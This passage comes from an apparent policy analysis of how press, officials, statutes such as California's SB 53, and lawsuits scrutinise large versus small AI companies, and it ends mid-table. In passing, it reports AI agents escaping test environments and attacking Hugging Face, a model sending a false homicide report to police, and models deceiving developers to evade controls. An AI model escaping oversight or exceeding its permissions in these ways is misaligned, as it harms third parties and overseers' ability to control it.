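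The neighbouring workplaces in the OSHA study may have responded more strongly than Amazon and Kairos because they could expect the same treatment. Inspectors were already visiting workplaces in the area, and the cutoff applied to everyone. A software company left out of one academic audit had less reason to expect to be included in another. The response to the Vox story on OpenAI's exit agreements was closer to the OSHA pattern. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish later said that his company had been removing promises not to criticise it from its standard agreements with departing staff since 1 June 2024, about two weeks after the story appeared. The timing suggests that the exposure of OpenAI had an effect, but this is one case.

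### Sources who can lose their jobs

Almost all the AI stories above depended on company insiders or internal documents. Insiders who expose a company risk their jobs. In 82% of the fraud cases in which an employee came forward by name, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing much of their former role. Money can make up for some of this. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where such claims are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who reveals that a model is dangerous would get nothing under that law unless the company had also defrauded the government.

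OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra story shows the risk. In September its security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to the Hindustan Times article, the staff found that some of the three had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

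OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they have admitted. It also insists that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face attack, although "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI says it generally keeps such matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account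 is right.

Even a justified dismissal could frighten other employees if they don't know what the offence was. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute, and their evidence is second-hand, but there was a similar case in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports the dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, which he had sent to three outside researchers.

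Supporters of concentration can reply that OpenAI's fame gave the three researchers some protection. Within days, news agencies had reported their side worldwide, and OpenAI had publicly answered their letter and repeated its promise to admit outside assessors. Staff dismissed by an unknown start-up could expect little such coverage or response. But when a field has few leading companies, a researcher whom one of them distrusts has fewer comparable employers to turn to.

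Outside assessors could also make the public less dependent on leaks. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff the kind of access Amodei called for, including to its offices and internal systems. But it has told its employees not to share model architectures, the basic designs of its systems, because it thinks the risk of leaks is too high. The Astra story concerned this kind of design secret, so the public would probably still need a reporter with a source inside the company to learn of it. METR has also said that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish from a similar trial.

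### Publishers who take money from AI companies

Since 2024 OpenAI has paid News Corp (which owns the Wall Street Journal), the Financial Times, and Condé Nast (which owns Wired) to license their articles for use in its products. A publisher that relies on this income might hesitate to offend OpenAI.

These outlets have published unfavourable stories despite the deals. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the October dismissals, the Financial Times reported the departure of OpenAI's head of ethics, and Wired described a messy reorganisation of the teams working to keep the company's most powerful models under control. But nobody outside the newsrooms can count the stories that editors softened or dropped. Dyck and colleagues describe how Fortune published its first critical article about Enron even after three Enron executives flew to New York to dissuade it. They suggest that perhaps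 only well-established publications with many advertisers can afford to offend one.

The same reasoning suggests that concentration makes licensing deals more dangerous. When only a few AI companies can afford large payments, a publisher that loses one deal may struggle to replace it. Conflicts of interest can also give journalists a reason to be harder on a company. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, and the reporter who wrote Platformer's exclusive discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

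## Hearings, letters and official inquiries

Officials, unlike reporters, can order a company to hand over documents. But many of the "probes" in the news consist of a letter that the company is free to ignore. The table lists fifteen of the main official actions on AI companies since 2023. Its last column gives the strongest grade of scrutiny that officials reached or, where no result is public, the grade they sought. The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers.

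| Date | Action | Companies named | What officials wanted | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing | OpenAI, IBM | Views on how to regulate AI | No licensing agency of the kind Sam Altman proposed | Attention |
| Sept–Dec 2023 | Nine closed Senate forums | Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Advice on legislation | A policy roadmap in May 2024 | Attention |
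| July–Aug 2024 | Senators' letters | OpenAI | Answers on safety and on staff who raise concerns | A written reply | Attention |
| Aug and Dec 2025 | Letters from dozens of attorneys general | About a dozen each time, including Anthropic, Apple, Character.AI (December), Chai AI, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI | Protection for children and other vulnerable users | No binding result | Attention |
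| Sept 2025 | FTC study orders | Character.AI, Google, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI | How they test companion chatbots for harm to children | The companies had to answer | Access |
| Sept 2025 | Senate hearing with parents | Character.AI, OpenAI | Testimony on harm to teenagers | Both companies announced new limits for teenagers within two months | Attention |
| Jan 2026 | Inquiry by California's attorney general | xAI | Facts about sexualised images of real people made with its Grok chatbot | xAI restricted such images | Access sought |
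| March 2026 | Pentagon "supply chain risk" label | Anthropic | An end to two limits on military use | Exclusion from Pentagon work; courts disagree | Consequence |
| June 2026 | Inquiry led by New York's attorney general | OpenAI | Facts about user data, advertising, and children's and older people's use | No announced result | Access sought |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department export-control order | Anthropic | Control of foreign access to two models | Anthropic switched both off for weeks | Consequence |
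| Aug 2026 | EU information requests | More than 30, of which officials named OpenAI and Anthropic | Evidence on security, outside testing, monitoring and training data | Answers under review | Access |
| Sept 2026 | Senator Josh Hawley's probe | OpenAI | An account of the Hugging Face break-in | No known result | Attention |
| Oct 2026 | FTC civil investigative demands | Anthropic, OpenAI | Documents on incidents and safeguards | A demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives | Access |
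| Nov 2026 | Further EU questions | Anthropic, OpenAI | The number and location of incidents | No announced result | Access sought |
| Dec 2026 | House interviews and Senate hearing | Nvidia | Facts about chips reaching China and the chief executive's conduct | A conditional subpoena for the commerce secretary | Access |

### Which companies appear

OpenAI appears in eleven of the fifteen actions and Anthropic in six. Google, Meta, xAI and the role-play chatbot company Character.AI appear in three each, and Microsoft, IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia in two each. Apple, Perplexity, Snap, Chai AI, Luka and Nomi AI appear once. Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai appear in none of the actions by name, though some may have received the EU's requests, which also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The table leaves out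 the restrictions that several governments placed on DeepSeek's app in 2025.

This fits the premise that officials spend their time on prominent firms. But a list of main actions is bound to exaggerate the pattern, because inquiries into obscure companies rarely become well known enough to be included. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported serious incidents in 2026, so officials may have been responding to those incidents rather than to the firms' prominence.

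The EU's questions to AI firms are a rough test of whether prominence attracts scrutiny. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told a meeting of scientific advisers on 9 October that AI agents had escaped control at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Four weeks later her officials sent detailed questions about incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two may have had the worst incidents, but Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If reporters mostly cover famous companies, officials who rely on press reports will mostly question those companies too.

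Officials seem to approach fewer companies when each one takes more work. The attorneys general wrote to about a dozen companies at a time, since adding a name to a letter takes almost no work. The EU could send a standard request for missing training summaries to more than 30. The FTC sent its study orders to seven companies (counting Instagram separately from Meta) and its long investigative demands to two. The companion chatbot makers Chai AI, Luka and Nomi AI received letters but appear in none of the stronger actions.

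Character.AI is the exception, a small company that received a compulsory order. A mother had already sued it over her son's death. This fits the argument's third premise, that outsiders examine little-known firms late and usually after harm.

### What compels an answer

A senator's letter or an invitation to testify or meet in private has no legal force. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one such meeting, planned with Senator Mark Warner days after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July. Companies usually accept these invitations because a refusal makes news, but they decide what to say.

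Anyone who defies a congressional committee's subpoena, an order to testify or produce documents, risks prosecution for contempt. Committees often need only threaten to issue one. In December the Senate Banking Committee voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick only if he failed to appear on the 17th as planned, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

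When the FTC suspects a breach of the law, it can issue a civil investigative demand and ask a court to enforce it. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic ran to more than 50 pages each. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, because the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. A company could have a dangerous model and still have told its customers nothing false about it, so even a thorough FTC inquiry might miss the danger.

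The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes an October 2026 study of nine companies, including airlines and retailers. They had 45 days to reply and could petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order. In announcing that study, the FTC complained that an earlier one had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because the agency had questioned consultancies and not the businesses that set prices.

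It is less clear whether companies must answer the EU's requests. Mätzler notes that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act, Mondaq explains, a company asked about an AI system may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a false reply. Requests to makers of general-purpose models fall under a separate article and must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

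Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, as the models in the summer's incidents were. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court may have to decide whether that reading is right.

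Even with these powers, officials still lack basic facts about the two most closely watched AI developers in the world. Virkkunen told ECO in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first requests and reported incidents as the law requires, but that her office still had no overall picture. One reason she gave was that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. Nearly four months after the Hugging Face break-in, she was sending them new questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

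Nvidia shows how long a famous company can go without close examination. Its chips train most of the leading chatbots, though it doesn't develop them itself. A year before the December hearing, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the security risks of its sales. At the hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts complained that Huang had personally told committee members that chip smuggling "was not an issue". The long interviews came only after revelations about Huang's relationship with a woman accused of spying for China. He says he did not believe she was a spy and denies giving her sensitive information.

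The interviews produced details that letters hadn't. Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips* reports that House members questioned Huang for 12 hours and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for about 10. Huang told them that he had taken his own phone and laptop to China, while Teter said his standard practice was to travel there with loaned devices. Officials could notice the difference because they had questioned two people from the same company, which no one had done during Nvidia's earlier years of prominence.

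### From inquiries to consequences

Few of these inquiries have forced a company to change anything. By 4 November the FTC had announced no case against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency had demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify, and people at other, unnamed AI companies had received similar demands.

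Congress has held hearings on AI since 2023 but has not passed a general law on frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump, but its measures, such as internal and external audits, are largely voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says has made a safety law more likely. On 30 November Amodei asked for a law that would let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain, but AP expects Trump to resist anything he thinks might slow the industry.

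The September 2025 hearing shows how hard it is to tell whether scrutiny changes what companies do. On the day parents testified, OpenAI announced plans to identify under-age users, and Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chats. But both companies were also facing lawsuits and FTC orders, so the hearing may have had little effect on these decisions.

### Danger or politics

Only two actions in the table forced a company to stop supplying something, and both applied to Anthropic. Critics say officials were punishing a political opponent.

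Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. According to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using Anthropic's Claude model in March 2025 and six months later insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain.

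Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government said restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable in military operations. Anthropic says that the law is aimed at hostile foreign actors and that the label was retaliation for its statements about AI safety.

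The courts have split, partly because Hegseth relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected the label under one of them, which requires that an adversary sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), which Formosa Deportiva republished. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. The majority held that this law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

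Whoever wins, this was a severe consequence based on little examination of danger. Anthropic had announced the two limits itself, so the Pentagon could know about them without inspecting the company's safety tests. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that keeping those limits has cost it revenue. It also wrote that the Pentagon suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company drop them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

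The June order had a clearer safety reason. An outside company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both fell under export controls. Anthropic disputes the claim. It couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone three days after their release, as Dagens PS's *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka* reports. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

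Administration officials also had the broader complaint that Anthropic was secretive and slow to report incidents, and the order followed a breakdown in talks with the company about AI risks, according to Emarat Al Youm's *أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها قُبيل أضخم اكتتاب عام* (2026). Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* is unconvinced and says the administration's treatment of Anthropic "reeks more of settling personal vendettas". It notes that the White House's 2 June executive order relied mainly on voluntary reviews of new models. Meta was then the only major US developer not to have agreed to such reviews.

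Neither point proves that the June order was unjustified, since a model with weak safeguards can be dangerous even if its maker has cooperated. The better test is whether officials treat similar failures alike. People also regularly get past the safeguards on other companies' models, but no other action in the table took a model off the market for that reason.

Politics better explains the harsh treatment of Anthropic than the overall pattern of scrutiny. The FTC sent its October demands to both Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU questioned the same two companies, though it has no part in the quarrel between Amodei and Trump. Forty-two attorneys general, too many to come from one party, back the New York inquiry into OpenAI.

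Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it does describe a drawback of prominence that advocates of concentration tend to leave out. When officials single out a famous company for its views, other companies may learn to keep quiet about danger.

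### Companies that report their own incidents

Disclosing incidents may also draw scrutiny to a company. The EU's AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The FTC's inquiry also followed a series of disclosed incidents. A company that never searches its records for such incidents has none to disclose, so officials have less reason to question it.

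The FTC has also included METR, which had examined incidents for both companies. Curi reported that outside AI organisations would receive demands later. If a company's private conversations with an evaluator can end up in a government file, its lawyers may advise it to tell the evaluator less.

Officials can answer that they object to late and incomplete reports, not to reporting. Infobae cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed telling the authorities about some incidents. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that the FTC's chairman helps to lead, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately. A rule that covers every company should reduce the advantage of hiding incidents. But officials can punish a company for hiding an incident only if they find out about it, which is less likely at a company that nobody is watching.

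So far the inquiries haven't stopped Anthropic from disclosing problems. After the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, the company disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to Philadelphia police. But the false report dated from July, and a company about to sell shares to the public has separate legal reasons to disclose bad news.

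## Laws that apply only above a size threshold

Officials choose which companies to call to a hearing or ask for documents, but a statute can impose duties on every company that meets a definition, including companies no official has thought about. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to do this for frontier AI. Its thresholds are based on computing power and revenue, not fame, though most of the companies that meet both are famous.

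### What SB 53 requires, and from whom

The first test in the law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is computing power. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model counts towards the total. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and cost about $140 million.

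The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Google DeepMind counts as large because of its parent's revenue, but an investor's revenue doesn't count toward a start-up's total if the investor doesn't control the start-up. A company that passes $500 million partway through a year stays in the lower tier until the following January.

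| Subject | Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Safety framework | – | Publish one, follow it, review it every year and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Models used internally | – | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
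| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | – |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following its framework |
| Safety staff | Not retaliate against those who report dangers | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

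The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but the Act provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that ignores its duties. Employees of either can sue over retaliation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for one with $10 billion it is 0.01%. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for the first company and $300 million for the second.

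Most of what the public learns comes from the safety framework, which each company writes for itself. It must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but the Act sets no minimum standard for what the company says about them. Officials also see the summaries about internal use, which are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

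Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, fame affects enforcement even among companies with identical duties, because reporters are more likely to notice violations by the better-known ones.

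The whistleblower rules are also narrow, protecting only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

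Other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. These rules also don't protect a safety researcher who talks to a reporter or an outside expert, the kind of contact OpenAI suspected before its October dismissals.

### How the bill shrank

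In early July 2025, the bill had a computing threshold but no revenue threshold. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding one of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also proposed independent yearly audits starting in 2030, a delay that would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

By September, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee describes these changes as a response to opponents' concerns, while *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least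 one change since July made the law stricter. The definition of a catastrophe now requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100.

Protecting start-ups is a good reason for the computing test but a weaker one for the revenue test. A company that can spend about $140 million on a training run can afford to write a safety plan. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million therefore helped companies that had enough money to train a frontier model but relatively modest sales. It did nothing for ordinary start-ups, which were already exempt.

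Lawmakers also made the definitions harder to update. The July version let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, though he would have needed new legislation to include poorer developers or those far behind the frontier. Under the final Act, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and companies can apply to themselves before they start training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state still faces.

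### The first tests of the law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that under the company's own framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

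The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves, which is that critics can more easily catch a company breaking a detailed framework than a vague one. OpenAI's prominence is probably part of the reason a watchdog and a national magazine compared a technical report with a policy document.

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested the rules on reporting incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think that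 last condition is the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Californian officials also concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

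The July 2025 wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It included any loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money. It also covered deception without requiring evidence that it increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI easily clears the revenue threshold, so in this case the definition of an incident mattered much more than the definition of a large developer.

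Outsiders therefore depended on voluntary disclosure to learn about the attack. OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The audits that lawmakers dropped would not have helped in 2026, because they would have started four years later.

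Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. OpenAI now wants the law to require that models be monitored during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The state's first public summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, with company names removed. If an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company isn't reportable, that summary may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

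### Which companies the law covers

It is uncertain how many companies California's SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, exceed it. Brookings also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among five to eight companies already under the law. That is hard to reconcile with its claim about computing power, because revenue alone doesn't bring a company under SB 53.

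A company can qualify by starting a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but nobody would be doing that if the line were hundreds of times beyond current practice. OpenAI's behaviour also supports Epoch. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the company said it was confident that it complied, though a developer below the line could have said that the law didn't apply. Brookings is therefore probably right that the law covers several companies and wrong that no model has reached the threshold. Outsiders still can't compile a definite list, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they use.

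The table applies the two tests to four kinds of company.

| Company | Above 10^26 operations? | Above $500 million in revenue? | Duties under SB 53 | Fine under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous laboratory with billions in revenue, such as OpenAI | Almost certainly | Yes | All | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A laboratory with a huge training run and almost no revenue | Yes | No | Incident reports, honest statements, protection of safety staff, and basic facts about any released model | None |
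| A foreign developer of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | No | Makes no difference | None | None |
| An app maker that builds on another company's model | No | Makes no difference | None | None |

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, may be an example of a laboratory with a huge training run and almost no revenue. It started with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a system far more capable than people. Investors have given it billions of dollars, but that money doesn't count as revenue. Its duties depend on whether it has begun a training run above 10^26 operations, which outsiders can't estimate without seeing the model. Even if it has, it doesn't have to publish any facts about the model until it makes it available to others.

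The foreign developer has no duties under SB 53 because its models are too small. The law doesn't exempt foreign companies or open-weight models, so the developer would have duties if it crossed the size threshold. The app maker is exempt even if it earns more than $500 million, because only a company that has itself used the required computing power counts as a frontier developer. It could harm many users without being covered by the law.

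### Thresholds in other laws

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with similar requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The main federal proposal, Republican Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

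| Law or bill | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | For most duties, annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | None |
| H.R. 9925, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
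| H.R. 9925, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

Illinois's SB 315 shares California's definition of an incident, so it has the same gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The EU sets its computing threshold at a tenth of California's and has no revenue test, so a developer without sales can still have the full duties once its model is on the European market.

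The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill in the House of Representatives, prints its computing threshold as "10✖26", or 260 operations, which is presumably a misprint for 10^26. The bill gives outsiders more access than SB 53 does. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, with a report at least every six months. These assessors could conclude that a company's safety plan is too weak, whereas California checks at most whether the company follows its plan.

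The bill would also close two of the gaps in SB 53. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it harmed nobody, and fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

### Whether size is a good guide to danger

Supporters of thresholds want to avoid burdening companies that pose little risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to cause catastrophes while sparing smaller companies. Thresholds also save officials' limited time. H.R. 9925, for example, requires the most demanding assessments only from companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

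A revenue threshold can miss risky developers, because a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and had earned OpenAI nothing. The law covered OpenAI because of its revenue from other products, but a laboratory that only tested models internally could create the same risk with no revenue.

Computing power corresponds more closely to danger, but the relationship changes over time. Cheaper chips push more companies above a fixed threshold, while better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and its developer would have no obligations under SB 53.

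California could recommend a lower threshold in its yearly review. H.R. 9925 would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. They could therefore exempt companies that had fallen behind the frontier, but could not extend the law to dangerous new models that needed less computing power.

Brookings reports concern that some companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Moving sales to a subsidiary wouldn't work, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because the law counts the operations used to train and modify a model but doesn't mention those that another model used to produce its training data. A developer might therefore train a small model on a large one's answers and stay below the threshold. Brookings cites no company that has done this to avoid the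 law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, perhaps years before it releases a product, and a developer could hardly stay below it and remain competitive. But private companies don't usually publish detailed accounts, so officials would need the power to inspect them. Many businesses also spend heavily on AI without building general-purpose models. A carmaker could exceed $1 billion through work on self-driving cars, and covering the carmaker would waste the scarce expertise the threshold is meant to save.

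H.R. 9925 avoids the carmaker problem by combining the spending test with a computing test. But it also requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not count as large. That averages only about $17 million a year, so the laboratory would meet the requirement soon after it began selling to businesses. Removing the revenue requirement would cover the laboratory from the start, and ordinary start-ups would remain exempt because they don't spend $1 billion.

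Changing the financial test would not affect the foreign developer or the app maker, because neither meets the computing threshold. A law could cover the developer by basing duties on what a model can do, as the EU partly does. Officials would then have to test models from companies they knew little about, which would take the expert time that size thresholds were supposed to save.

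## Lawsuits against firms that can pay

Plaintiffs also consider a company's size, because they can't collect money it doesn't have. Their expected gain is the chance of winning multiplied by what the defendant could pay, minus the cost of the case. A rich company is therefore a better target than a poor one even if both are equally dangerous. Plaintiffs can also force a company to disclose information, which reporters can't do. Once a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, it enters discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a company that holds something back.

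### The same injury at two companies

Suppose a chatbot's advice injures someone, who sues and has a 30% chance of being awarded $20 million. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a company worth $500 billion with a start-up that has $2 million and no insurance.

| | $500 billion company | Start-up with $2 million |
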